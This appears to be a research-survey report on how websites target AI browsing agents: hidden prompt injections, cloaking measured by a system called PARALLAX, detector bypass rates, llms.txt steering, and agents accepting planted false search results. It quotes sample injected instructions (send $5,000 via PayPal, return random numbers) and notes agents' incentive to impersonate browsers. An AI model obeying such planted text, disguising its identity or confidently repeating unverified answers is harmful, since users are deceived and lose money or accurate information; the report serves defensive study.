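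The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% were invisible to people. More than half of the total (7,887) were in response headers, and another 2,892 were in comments, metadata and structured data meant for search engines. When the researchers opened the pages, they could still find 2,703 hidden instructions and 236 visible ones in ordinary page elements. The most common ways of hiding text were giving it low contrast, covering it with something else, and placing it outside the visible area. Many pages combined several of these methods.

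A rendering comparison that uses only the page's file would miss the headers. This probably matters little, because an agent that never receives the headers can't obey them.

Only 13 of the instructions were attempts to steal secrets. Far more were meant to disrupt AI systems (8,894), protect personal information or copyright (4,093), make bots reveal themselves (3,096), or promote a product, person or source (1,521). The most common template was a disruptive one, an instruction to return random numbers. Some instructions fell into more than one group.

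In April 2026 Google published a similar study, *AI threats in the wild*, based on monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged in the document, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and notices telling AI agents to stay away. One site included text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

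Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Google described most of the attempts as unsophisticated and found no significant number of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

Unit 42's March 2026 collection describes 12 cases in detail and lists 22 techniques. The most elaborate case, a scam advertisement for military glasses, contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, apparently in the hope that at least one would work. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad-review system. Other pages contained instructions for agents to print the word "cabbage" five million times, buy running shoes, or send $5,000 through PayPal.

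In Unit 42's wider data, 37.8% of the instructions were in plain view, often in a footer that few people read. Khodayari and colleagues found a much lower share, even among instructions in ordinary page elements. The studies used different sources, a security company's own detections and a public archive, and neither is a random sample of the pages that agents visit. If Unit 42's figure is closer to what agents encounter, a rendering comparison would miss more than a third of the instructions, because it detects only text that people can't see.

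The two archive studies would also miss text that a site sends only to agents, although Chen and colleagues found little of it. A bigger gap is that both studies began by searching for phrases typical of instructions. Neither search would have found the Harbour's hidden "Double room €180", which is false but contains no instruction. Nobody seems to have counted hidden false statements like this.

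### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They presented each page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the instructions in 81 runs (1.6%).

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
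| Structured snapshot from the browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full response with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Many of the failures occurred because the page was too long for the model, so the low rates for source code and full responses partly reflect runs that produced no answer. The snapshot is a fairer comparison with plain text because few snapshot runs failed. Models still obeyed the instructions less than a third as often with the snapshot as with plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think the structure helps a model recognise that an instruction doesn't belong to the article. The snapshot may also have left out some of the hidden text.

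Converting a page to plain text weakens security because it discards the styling that shows a sentence was invisible and leaves that sentence next to the genuine ones. A developer who wants plain text could run the rendering comparison first and convert only the visible part. Small models were the most vulnerable, obeying hidden instructions 8% of the time when they received plain text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found low success rates when they tested seven agents on real instructions collected from the web. The unmodified instructions succeeded on 0.49 to 4% of tasks. The researchers then had a program rewrite each failed instruction using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95% against the other five. The original rates were therefore low largely because instructions found on the web are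 crude. An attacker who can test against the same agent in advance could succeed much more often.

### Detectors and their error rates

Perplexity's BrowseSafe detector checks a page for instructions before the agent's main model receives it. On a test set in which about half the pages contained an attack, it caught 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of its flags were correct, according to Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench*. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged just under 2% of the pages without an attack. The security company Lasso got past it more often, with a reported bypass rate of 36% within hours using standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

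The original BrowseSafe study found that detectors caught hidden attacks more easily than attacks written into visible text. A command in a hidden form field looks more out of place than a sentence that matches the surrounding paragraph. Visible instructions are hard for both rendering comparisons and trained detectors to catch, so the two methods complement each other less than they might seem to.

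For *BrowseSafe++*, a Perplexity and Purdue team built a larger test set of 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an instruction. Most of the instructions came from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Attacked pages tend to cover different subjects from other pages, and the pairing prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognizing those subjects.

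The team trained two small detectors on these pairs, one for text and one for screenshots. Their published accuracy figures work out as follows:

| Form of the page | Attacked pages caught | Honest pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 98% | 1.4% |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.4% |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models in the test, caught 96 to 97% of attacked pages in the three text forms but wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of pages without attacks. The small text detector is also cheaper, at about 18 cents per thousand pages versus $19 or more for the leading general models.

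Checking more than one text form of a page can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single form and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text forms counted. This rule presumably also adds false alarms, since a page with no attack has three chances to be flagged.

The team kept an instruction only if it appeared in all four forms, including the screenshot. The test therefore measures how well detectors recognise instructions that a person could also have seen, so these results provide little evidence about hidden text.

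Even at the 1.4% rate, the detector would raise many false alarms on the open web. If eight pages in a million contain instructions, as in the Common Crawl scan, the detector would probably find all eight and wrongly flag about 13,500 others. The true number of attacked pages is certainly higher, because the scan looked only for known phrases. But even if it were a hundred times higher, more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong. An agent could remove suspicious passages without interrupting its user, but it might sometimes remove something the user needed.

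### A hidden sentence and a false price

A rendering comparison on the assistant's copy gives different results for a hidden €180 and for a €180 that the server puts in the normal place:

| Method | Prices in the code | Price on screen | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | €150 and €180 | €150 | €180 |
| Price changed on the server | €180 | €180 | nothing |

The comparison reveals the hidden sentence because the browser leaves it out when it draws the page. This would work even if the sentence had misled the assistant's model, since the comparison is a simple subtraction that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

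When the server changes the price, the code and the screen agree because the browser draws the page from the same false response. Reading the price from a screenshot or the accessibility tree gives €180 again. For the same reason, comparing the code with the screen would not reveal Natalie Carter's inflated résumé or the Ally Bank advertisement in TIME's Markdown copy, where the sponsored text is not hidden. If the assistant saved a screenshot to show Mara later, she would see an ordinary hotel page with a room at €180.

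## What popular websites served to declared AI agents in October 2026

If the Harbour Hotel changes the price on its server, Mara's assistant can notice only by comparing two views of the page. Chen and colleagues made that comparison on 4,705 popular websites in October 2026. Their system, PARALLAX, requests each page under the names of well-known AI agents and also as an otherwise identical browser. Earlier studies of AI crawlers used one identity at a time, so they could show whether a site admitted an agent, but not whether the agent got the same page as a person.

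### Eighteen requests for one page

PARALLAX uses 16 identities:

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| Reference | Chrome |
| Fetchers that open a page when a user asks | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User |
| Crawlers for AI search | OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot |
| Crawlers for AI training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot |
| Search engines' crawlers | Googlebot, Bingbot |
| Controls | Firefox, HeadlessChrome, python-requests, an unknown research bot |
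| Format test | Chrome asking for Markdown |

The controls help explain any difference. The Firefox control shows whether sites react to any change of name. The research bot names no company, so it shows how sites treat an unknown bot. HeadlessChrome (Chrome running without a visible window) and python-requests (a common download library) are names that sites associate with automation.

In the main sweep, every request came from the same program on a university campus. The program runs no scripts, but it copies the message Chrome sends to set up encryption. It sends the same headers under every name, so the requests differed only in the User-Agent string or, for the Markdown test, in the line that lists acceptable formats. This avoids most of the problem that misled Lane in his first test of TIME. However, a visitor that calls itself ChatGPT-User but otherwise looks like Chrome is unusual,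 and some sites may have reacted to that.

For each page, PARALLAX makes its first and last requests as Chrome. In between, it requests the page as each of the other 15 identities in random order, and once more as Chrome at a random point. With two seconds between requests, all 18 take a minute or two. The sweep covered each site's homepage and up to two pages linked from it, leaving out logins, shopping carts, search pages and legal notices.

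PARALLAX uses the first and last Chrome copies to measure how much the page changes between loads. To test the method, it treats the third Chrome copy as if an agent had requested it. Sites have no reason to treat that request differently from the other two, so any site flagged in this test is a false alarm.

The random position matters because two copies of a page tend to be more alike when they are requested close together. If the third Chrome request always came right after the first, the two copies would nearly match, while the page would have more time to change before an agent's request in the middle of the sequence. The test would then underestimate the false-positive rate for agents.

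Chen and colleagues also tested whether sites were reacting to the name, the software or the network. They repeated parts of the sweep from a home internet line and from a data centre in Australia, using a sample of 2,000 sites. On the campus network, they tried Chrome and four of the bot names with two real browsers, one running without a window and one running normally with its automation flag removed.

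### Subtracting the page's own changes

PARALLAX reduces each copy to its main text, so a Markdown copy and an ordinary web page with the same words count as identical. It then splits the text into overlapping runs of five words. The difference between two copies, d, is the share of all runs in the two copies that appear in only one of them. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no run in common.

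If B1 and B2 are the first and last browser copies and A is the agent's copy, the main measure is:

displacement = min(d(B1, A), d(B2, A)) − d(B1, B2)

Suppose the two browser copies differ by 0.10 because the page rotates its headlines. The agent's copy differs from the first by 0.40 and from the second by 0.35. The displacement is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX flags the page. Using the nearer browser copy prevents some false alarms. For example, if the site publishes an update halfway through the requests, an agent that gets the new version will match the last browser copy.

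Displacement can miss a short addition to a long page, so a second measure, called the excess, covers only added text. It counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy and in neither browser copy, including hidden text, and subtracts the number of words one browser copy typically adds to the other. Its threshold was 8 words on stable pages and up to 16 on pages that change a lot. PARALLAX flags a page if either measure is over its threshold.

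Chen and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the sites so that the third Chrome request would flag at most 1% of sites. When they applied the thresholds to the other half, it flagged 0.9%. Without calibration, it flagged 7.2% of the 4,705 sites, or about 339.

To measure how much PARALLAX misses, the researchers served 40 articles from their own server and changed them only for requests that declared an AI agent's name. There were 36 kinds of change, including deleted paragraphs, altered digits, and extra text in visible and hidden places. Using both measures, PARALLAX found 97% of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. Displacement alone found 25% of the changes, and excess alone found 89% but missed every deletion. With only one browser copy to compare against, the thresholds had to be higher to avoid false alarms, and the share found fell to 77%. Small deletions were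 the hardest to detect, at 42%.

A single false price is close to the limit of what this method can detect, and whether it is detected depends on how long the page is and how often the price appears. Suppose the Harbour's page has 500 words and never changes on its own. Replacing one price alters five runs of five words, so the displacement is 10/501, or 0.02, which is below the threshold. A label such as "Double room €180" is also too short for the excess to detect. If the price appears in three places, the displacement rises to 30/511, or 0.06, and PARALLAX flags the page.

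### From 216 altered sites to four

The sweep began with the 10,000 most popular domains on the Tranco list, a ranking that researchers use. Of these, 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. Chen and colleagues then merged domains that belonged to the same site, such as the 137 country versions of one search engine. They also dropped sites where any of the three Chrome requests failed, which left 4,705 sites.

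| Name sent from the campus | Sites that refused | Sites that altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

About 997 sites refused ChatGPT-User, while about 9 refused the third Chrome request. About 216 sites gave ChatGPT-User altered content, of which about 42 would be expected by chance. Many of the rest seem to treat any unfamiliar client differently, since the unknown research bot got altered content on about 136 sites. Subtracting those 136 from the 216 leaves about 80 sites, or 1.7%, that seem to have responded to the name ChatGPT-User itself. The same subtraction for Claude-User leaves about 14.

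Most of the changes made to pages requested under AI names were probably deliberate, because they appeared again on repeat visits a few days later. By contrast, only 5 of the 41 pages flagged on the third Chrome request were flagged again.

Deliberate alterations are often harmless. The most common kinds were shorter pages and pages with different text, and the unknown research bot received these about as often as the AI agents did. Many sites apparently serve a simpler version to anything that isn't a browser. However, AI agents received added text more often than the unknown bot, by up to 0.7 percentage points, or about 33 sites.

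Chen and colleagues then looked for added text written for AI systems. A small language model sorted the text that only agents had received and marked 177 sites, but most of these had block notices or sign-in prompts. The researchers read the marked passages, along with any others that mentioned AI or sponsorship, and were left with four sites. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and one put an introduction for AI readers before its documentation. The fourth was the news publisher whose copies for AI systems carried a bank's advertisement.

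So at most four of the 216 altered sites, under 2%, had text that was both addressed to AI systems and withheld from browsers. Of those four, only the advertisement is clearly something a user would want to know about. Four may be an undercount, because PARALLAX's automatic search for instructions used a list of typical phrases, and three of the four sites were found only when people read the text. But a smaller test had a similar result. According to Chen and colleagues, a developer who probed 300 sites for *I Measured What 300 Websites Actually Serve to AI Agents* (2026) found a handful of Markdown copies and one hidden passage.

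Altered content was most common on travel sites (8.4%) and shopping sites (7.5%). These figures are weak evidence that sites showed agents false prices, though false prices would be most profitable there. The sample had only 83 travel sites, so 8.4% is about seven sites, and a simpler layout for bots counts as altered content just as a different price does.

### Refusals depend mainly on the name

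Chen and colleagues do not count a refusal as cloaking, but it can still affect what the user learns. Suppose the Harbour refuses Mara's assistant and a booking site lets it in. The assistant may report the booking site's price, and unless it mentions the refusal, Mara won't know that the assistant never checked the hotel's own price. In the researchers' tests, agents that answered from a block page nearly always gave their users materially different information.

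To separate the effects of the name, the software and the network, they used 1,028 sites that they could reach in every combination. They compared each request with a full Chrome browser on the campus network:

| What changed | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| A download program that calls itself Chrome | 10.4% |
| A browser without a window that calls itself Chrome | 12.9% |
| A full browser that calls itself Perplexity-User | 16.6% |
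| A full browser that calls itself ChatGPT-User | 19.3% |
| A full browser that calls itself GPTBot | 24.8% |

About a tenth of these sites refused clients that identified themselves as Chrome but were not full browsers. Using a better browser hardly helped clients that gave an AI agent's name. Changing the software moved their refusal rate by at most six percentage points, and switching to a home internet connection lowered it by three or four.

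Across the whole sample of sites, rates were lower from the home line (16.0% for ChatGPT-User) and lowest from the data centre (11.9%). This is surprising, because sites tend to distrust data centres. The study's design probably explains part of it. The home and data-centre sweeps covered only homepages, whereas the campus sweep covered up to three pages per site, which gave each site more chances to refuse. PARALLAX also drops any site that refuses Chrome, so the figures leave out sites that refuse all visitors from a data centre.

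When the simple download program called itself Chrome instead of an AI agent, 61% of the refusals disappeared (69% from the home line). Agents therefore have a strong incentive to hide what they are. Chen and colleagues link this incentive to one company's observed switch to a generic browser name, citing Cloudflare's 2025 accusation that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers. They present the figure as a measure of what agents lose by identifying themselves honestly, and do not recommend impersonating a browser.

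### Who does the refusing

Many websites pay a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai to receive their requests and block unwanted traffic. These two companies handled requests for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI agents. Most of those refusals used the company's own block page, so the company was enforcing the rule even where the site's owner had chosen it.

The two companies seem to apply different rules:

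| Sites that refused | Unknown research bot | ChatGPT-User |
|---|---|---|
| Behind Akamai | 32% | 45% |
| Behind Cloudflare | 0.9% | 27% |

Akamai's customers block many kinds of bots, and those with an AI name are only somewhat more likely to be refused. Almost all sites behind Cloudflare admitted the unknown bot, so blocking there must depend on recognising particular names.

That result fits poorly with what Cloudflare has published. In July 2026, Lee and Becker wrote in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. The research bot was unverified, but it looked like Chrome in everything except its name, so Cloudflare's software may not have identified it as a bot.

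Cloudflare now sorts AI bots by purpose. "Search" bots build an index, "Training" bots collect material for models, and "Agent" bots, such as ChatGPT-User, act for a person in real time. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, a site owner can block each group everywhere or only on pages with advertisements, and the block covers both verified bots and unverified ones that seem to belong to the group. ChatGPT-User therefore can't get past a block on agents by proving its identity.

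Most sites that refused one AI name also refused others. About a third of the sites (1,522) refused at least one of the eight AI names, and 726 refused all eight. Another 350 refused only the training crawlers, and 16 refused only the fetchers that work for a user. News sites were more likely to refuse training crawlers than a client calling itself Googlebot (28% against 18%), which suggests a rule aimed at AI training. Travel sites refused many kinds of bot, turning away 37% of requests from the users' fetchers, 39% from the client calling itself Googlebot and 18% from the unknown bot.

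Less popular sites refuse agents less often. Chen and colleagues also tested 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million. About 20 to 22% of these sites refused the training crawlers, not far below the rate for popular sites, but only 8 to 11% refused the fetchers that act for users. An assistant that mostly visits small sites will therefore be refused at a lower rate than the headline figure.

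### What sites say and what they do

A site's robots.txt is a public text file that bots are supposed to read before fetching anything else. The owner can use it to state which bots are welcome, but it can't stop a bot that ignores it. Blocking requires a separate system, and OpenAI advises site owners who want its crawlers to visit to check both.

A site's robots.txt often doesn't match how its server responds. Robots.txt files excluded the users' fetchers on 7% of sites, but 62% of those sites served the fetchers anyway. Sites whose robots.txt had not excluded the fetcher accounted for 88% of the refusals, which a survey of robots.txt files alone would miss.

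The first mismatch arises because many site owners rely on bots to obey robots.txt, and whether a bot does so depends on the company that runs it. Anthropic applies robots.txt to Claude-User, while OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit. Two assistants could therefore treat the same file differently, and only one would report that it could not read the page.

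The second mismatch might come from owners who switch on a blocking service and never update robots.txt. Cloudflare has started to address this with Bot Preference Sync, which rewrites a site's robots.txt to match its blocking settings (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). But much of the mismatch arises because many sites refuse visitors that claim to be an agent and can't prove it, a policy that robots.txt can't express.

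Chen and colleagues found this by comparing their own requests with those of a verified fetcher. Their requests could use the name Claude-User but could not come from Anthropic's published network addresses, so they asked Claude to fetch 326 pages through Anthropic's product. They first had Claude fetch from their own server to confirm that its requests used the same name and came from a published address.

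For 180 of these pages, sites had refused the researchers' requests, which used the fetcher's name without verification. The real fetcher received 77% of these pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked it on 2%. The rest were errors. The fetcher therefore received about nine in ten of the pages it tried to fetch. It received 90% of the refused pages behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare.

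Most of the refusals in the table of names are therefore better read as refusals of an impostor. Websites have long refused false Googlebots too, which probably explains why the name Googlebot did no better than ChatGPT-User. The 17.7% refusal rate for Claude-User is an upper limit for Anthropic's own fetcher, and the true rate is probably much lower. The figure is more realistic for a small developer whose agent gives its name honestly but has no published addresses.

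The test covered one company's fetcher and mainly recorded whether a page arrived, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a verified fetcher gets the same text as a person.

### Copies that sites make for machines

Some sites openly offer machines a separate version of a page. These versions cause many of the differences that a comparison fetch finds, so a detector needs to recognise them.

The oldest kind is prerendering, in which the server runs a page's scripts and sends crawlers the finished page. PARALLAX's main sweep ran no scripts, so on such a site the browser copy was nearly empty and the agent's copy was full of text. This happened on 0.2 to 0.6% of sites under AI names, and on 0.1% for the unknown bot. A person whose browser ran the scripts might well have seen the same text as the agent, so a detector can avoid the false alarm by opening the page in a real browser before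 comparing.

Google's *Dynamic rendering as a workaround* does not recommend dynamic rendering as a long-term solution. It also does not specify how similar the versions served to crawlers and to people must be to avoid counting as cloaking, so it gives detectors no threshold to use.

Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a service, launched in February 2026, that converts web pages to Markdown on request. The client adds "text/markdown" to its Accept header, which lists the formats it accepts, and Cloudflare fetches the ordinary page, converts it and sends the result. Conversion reduced Cloudflare's own announcement from 16,180 tokens to 3,150. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, already request this format.

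Here the server chooses its response by the requested format and does not need to identify the visitor. Mara could request the Markdown copy of a hotel's page and get what her assistant got, so that copy is much easier to check than TIME's, which depended on the visitor's name. Cloudflare also labels the response with a "Vary: Accept" header.

A site can write its own Markdown version and put anything in it. When Chen and colleagues requested Markdown while identifying as Chrome, 6.2% of sites sent text that differed from the ordinary page, a higher rate than under any AI name. Nineteen of the sites addressed AI systems in the Markdown, mostly to point them to an index or explain what the copy was for. Three tried to influence the model. Two documentation sites told it to trust the page over what it learned in training, and one company told AI assistants how to describe the company and which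 categories to leave it out of.

The third kind is llms.txt, a file proposed in 2024 in which a site can describe itself and list its main pages for language models. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 1,144 (17%) had one. Most were unremarkable, but about 70 sites used the file to tell models how to describe them, which of their pages to prefer over other sites' pages, or which of their products to recommend. Far more sites try to influence models through this public file than through text they send only to agents. Anyone can read the file, but few users will think to.

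### What the search engines allow

Google and Microsoft have given site owners little reason to make these copies for search. Google (2026) announced a guide to its AI search features in May. The guide says site owners need neither llms.txt nor Markdown, because Google Search does not use them. Search Engine Journal reported that, after questions from site owners, Google added that keeping such files for other services would neither help nor harm a site's ranking.

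Some of their staff are less neutral. John Mueller of Google called serving Markdown to AI bots "a stupid idea", according to Search Engine Journal, days before Cloudflare launched its service. PPC Land's *Google and Bing say no* (2026) quotes his answer to a question about separate pages for language models: "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" Fabrice Canel of Microsoft replied that Bing, its search engine, would "crawl anyway to check similarity", and that pages people never look at tend to break without anyone noticing. PPC Land treats both answers as warnings that such pages violate the rules against cloaking, though neither man went that far.

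Canel's remark also describes a comparison fetch by a company that can send requests from its own verified addresses and penalise a site if the copies do not match. An AI company could do the same for its agents, but it would also need to tell site owners what counts as a violation.

Existing search rules would cover some of this conduct if it were aimed at a search engine. One of Google's examples of cloaking is text that a site inserts only when the User-Agent string belongs to a search engine. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Search Engine Journal reported that Bing's guidelines gained a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, but that section concerns the models behind Bing and Copilot. Neither Google's nor Bing's rules clearly apply if a site sends special text only to ChatGPT-User or Claude-User.

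### Cloaking that the sweep could not reach

The finding that agent-only text is rare is weak evidence about whether shops and hotels quote agents different prices. A hotel usually quotes a price only after the visitor enters dates. PARALLAX filled in no forms and skipped search pages and shopping carts, so it probably never reached the kind of page where Mara's assistant saw €180. It also compares only text, so it would miss a price inside an image.

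The sites were also popular. An attacker who wants to steal data from agents may set up a new domain and lead agents to it, and that domain would not be among the top 10,000. The sample of less popular sites extended to rank one million but contained only 2,047 sites. If one site in 10,000 were malicious, a sample that size would probably contain none.

All the measurements come from one week in October, when the rules were changing. In July Cloudflare announced that from 15 September its new customers' sites would block agents by default on pages with advertisements. It also planned to block Googlebot on sites that had opted out of AI training. By the time the new defaults arrived, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) had introduced an "Accountable" designation, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that sites could disallow training and still appear in search. Refusal rates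 could be quite different in a year. The measurements also cover only three network locations, two of them in the same country, where a national filter made some sites unreachable.

The most serious gap is that PARALLAX misses content served only to verified fetchers. If the Harbour Hotel checks network addresses and serves its €180 page only to the real ChatGPT-User, PARALLAX would record a refusal or no difference. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their figures for altered content as lower limits.

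The companies that run the agents could fill this gap by sending the same 18 requests from their own addresses. This would take little computing time, since the campus sweep of 19,678 pages took about two hours on one 16-core machine.

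## Whether a model can tell from the page alone

PARALLAX compares several copies of a page. Mara's assistant usually has only one when it decides whether to book, so it has to judge that copy using its model's existing knowledge. This sometimes works, because many false pages contain clues.

### Clues in a single copy

A page may contradict a fact the model learned in training, something the agent has read elsewhere, or another part of the same page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* gives an example of the last kind. An invented article reports that Google bought Instagram in 2012, then describes how Instagram became central to Facebook's advertising.

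Text addressed to AI systems is another clue, since most site owners write for people. An agent should also be wary of a page that is too convenient. For example, a question with five unusual conditions would normally take several sources to answer, so a single page that covers all five and names the answer is suspicious.

The deceptions described so far offer very different amounts of help:

| Deception | Clue available to the model |
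|---|---|
| Zychlinski's documentation page | An odd demand for a secret key |
| TIME's copy for AI systems | A label marking the text as sponsored |
| Natalie Carter's résumé | None, unless another source contradicts it |
| The Harbour Hotel's €180 | None, unless another site lists the room at €150 |

### How altered pages changed the answers

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a model answers from the copy a site gives agents. They used 331 pages that sites had altered for a declared agent and 38 that sites had refused to serve. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters summarised each page in three sentences and answered a question about what the site offered. Each model did this from the agent's copy and from two browser copies.

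Another model then judged whether a user would get materially different information. Two browser copies of the same page can also lead to different answers, up to 25% of the time for some combinations of model and alteration, so the researchers subtracted that rate from the rate for the agent's copy. If the agent's copy changed 70% of answers and the second browser copy changed 15%, the effect would be 55 percentage points.

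| What the site did | Effect across the six models |
|---|---|
| Refused the agent | 83 to 100 points |
| Shortened the page | 61 to 78 points |
| Replaced the text | 31 to 60 points |

Every kind of alteration changed all six models' answers by more than chance would explain. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons.

These figures show that users would get different information, but not whether the models suspected anything. When a site blocks the agent, the best reply is to say so, and that would presumably count as a material change too. The results for shortened and replaced pages are more worrying, because those pages look normal and an accurate summary of them can still mislead the user.

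A separate test looked at text that tells models what to say. The researchers took 66 instructions from sites' llms.txt files, such as how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend, and wrote 118 questions whose answers the instructions might change. The six models answered each question with the instruction in place and again with it removed. They also did this under two prompts, a plain one and one that marked retrieved text as untrusted:

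| Answers in line with the instruction | Instruction removed | Instruction kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50.0% | 56.9% | 6.9 points |
| Prompt marking text as untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% | 6.7 points |

About half of the answers matched the instruction even when the models never saw it, probably because a site's homepage already describes the site the way its owner wants. The warning lowered both rates by about three points, so it seems to have made the models rely slightly less on everything on the page without helping them single out the instruction. All six models are small or fairly old, and a stronger model might respond better to the warning. But many of these instructions are also hard to object to, because a company's request that assistants describe it in a certain way looks much like ordinary marketing.

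### When the search results are false

Several groups have given agents false information on purpose, which makes it possible to measure how often they accept it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models on 418 factual questions. The agents searched the web as usual, but a program rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question about the German chancellor, the researchers tried three kinds of false answer:

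| False answer | Example | Agents that repeated it | When the model knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented | "Teslan Fengrave" | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated | "11" | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The last column covers questions that a model had answered correctly, without searching, in at least two of three attempts.

A model is sometimes right to repeat a search result that contradicts its memory. Its memory stops when its training ends, so if it always relied on memory, it would name the wrong chancellor after every change of government. The agents accepted false answers more often for facts that change quickly, but they also accepted them for facts that can't change. All 14 models had learned that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered results.

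Deferring to the page makes the most sense for facts like a room price. Tonight's price cannot be in the model's training data, and the hotel's own website would normally be the best source.

A model's own knowledge helps more when the false information is crude. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document for every query, and controlled whether each document was true, relevant and from a credible-looking source. When every document contained severe factual errors, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of one set of questions correctly, close to its 66% without searching. On a second set of questions, too recent or obscure for the models to know, correct answers fell almost to zero.

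The agents made less use of signs that a source was unreliable. Some documents imitated sensational articles from known fake-news sites, although their facts were correct. The open search model Search-R1 answered 79% of questions correctly from these documents and 80% from respectable-looking ones, and it almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini at low effort declined more often, but still in only 22.5% of runs, up from 14%.

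### How often agents checked further

An agent that finds a surprising claim can look for another source. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a test in which this would always have worked. They generated 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so no model could know the answers from training. In half of the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. Several true articles contradicted it, and the agent could search and read up to 100 times.

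With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls with the article and 6.45 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The human sample was small and covered only one of the four invented worlds, so it mainly shows that the questions could be answered. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the gap between people and models is too large to blame on unclear questions.

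The agents in Salesforce's experiments checked even less once they had found a false page. For each of 641 questions that normally require many searches, the company wrote false documents that appeared to meet every condition in the question. When it inserted one into the search results, two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. They searched less than usual and reported more confidence. According to Salesforce, they switched from looking for an answer to trying to confirm the one they had, and often gave that answer even when they could not confirm it.

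In a more realistic version, Salesforce placed the false documents among more than 100,000 genuine ones and left the agent to find them. The larger model then gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Salesforce sells AI agents and promotes its own safeguards for them in the same article, but its results fit those of the university researchers.

Other agents did search more when their evidence was bad. In the *DeepStress* tests, the average cost of a run, which depends partly on the number of searches, was nearly twice as high with the worst documents as with the best. When every document was irrelevant, GPT-5-mini at high effort used up its limit of 100 searches in 70% of runs. The difference is probably that irrelevant results leave the question open, so the agent keeps looking, whereas a neat false answer gives it a reason to stop. Rousseau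 and colleagues also concluded that agents rejected irrelevant documents more easily than relevant but false ones.

Further searching helps if the false documents contradict each other. When about half of the documents were false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort was right 68% of the time, compared with 31% when all of them were false. Only the true documents agreed with one another, so an agent that read enough documents could find the answer that kept recurring. A cloaking hotel can avoid such contradictions by showing €180 on the room page, in the search form and at checkout.

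Searching can be worse than not searching if nothing corrects a false source. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading search results did worse than agents given no search results. Agents can also encounter bad sources without a deliberate attack. *SafeSearch* (2025) collected 8,933 websites from Google's top results and flagged 4.3% as probable content farms, which publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

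### False leads in security tasks

An agent that follows a false lead may still recover. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, measured this with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to break into a practice website and retrieve a secret string called a flag. They wrote 11 new challenges, so no model could have seen the solutions. With the challenges in their original form, six models captured 136 flags in 330 attempts (41%).

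The researchers then added one of 14 traps to the pages. Some pointed to a fake administration page, while others suggested a false format for the flag or advertised a worthless file. Many contained no instruction, so a filter for prompt injection might well miss them. The original weakness remained, so the same attack would still retrieve the flag. The agents did not know that the pages might contain traps.

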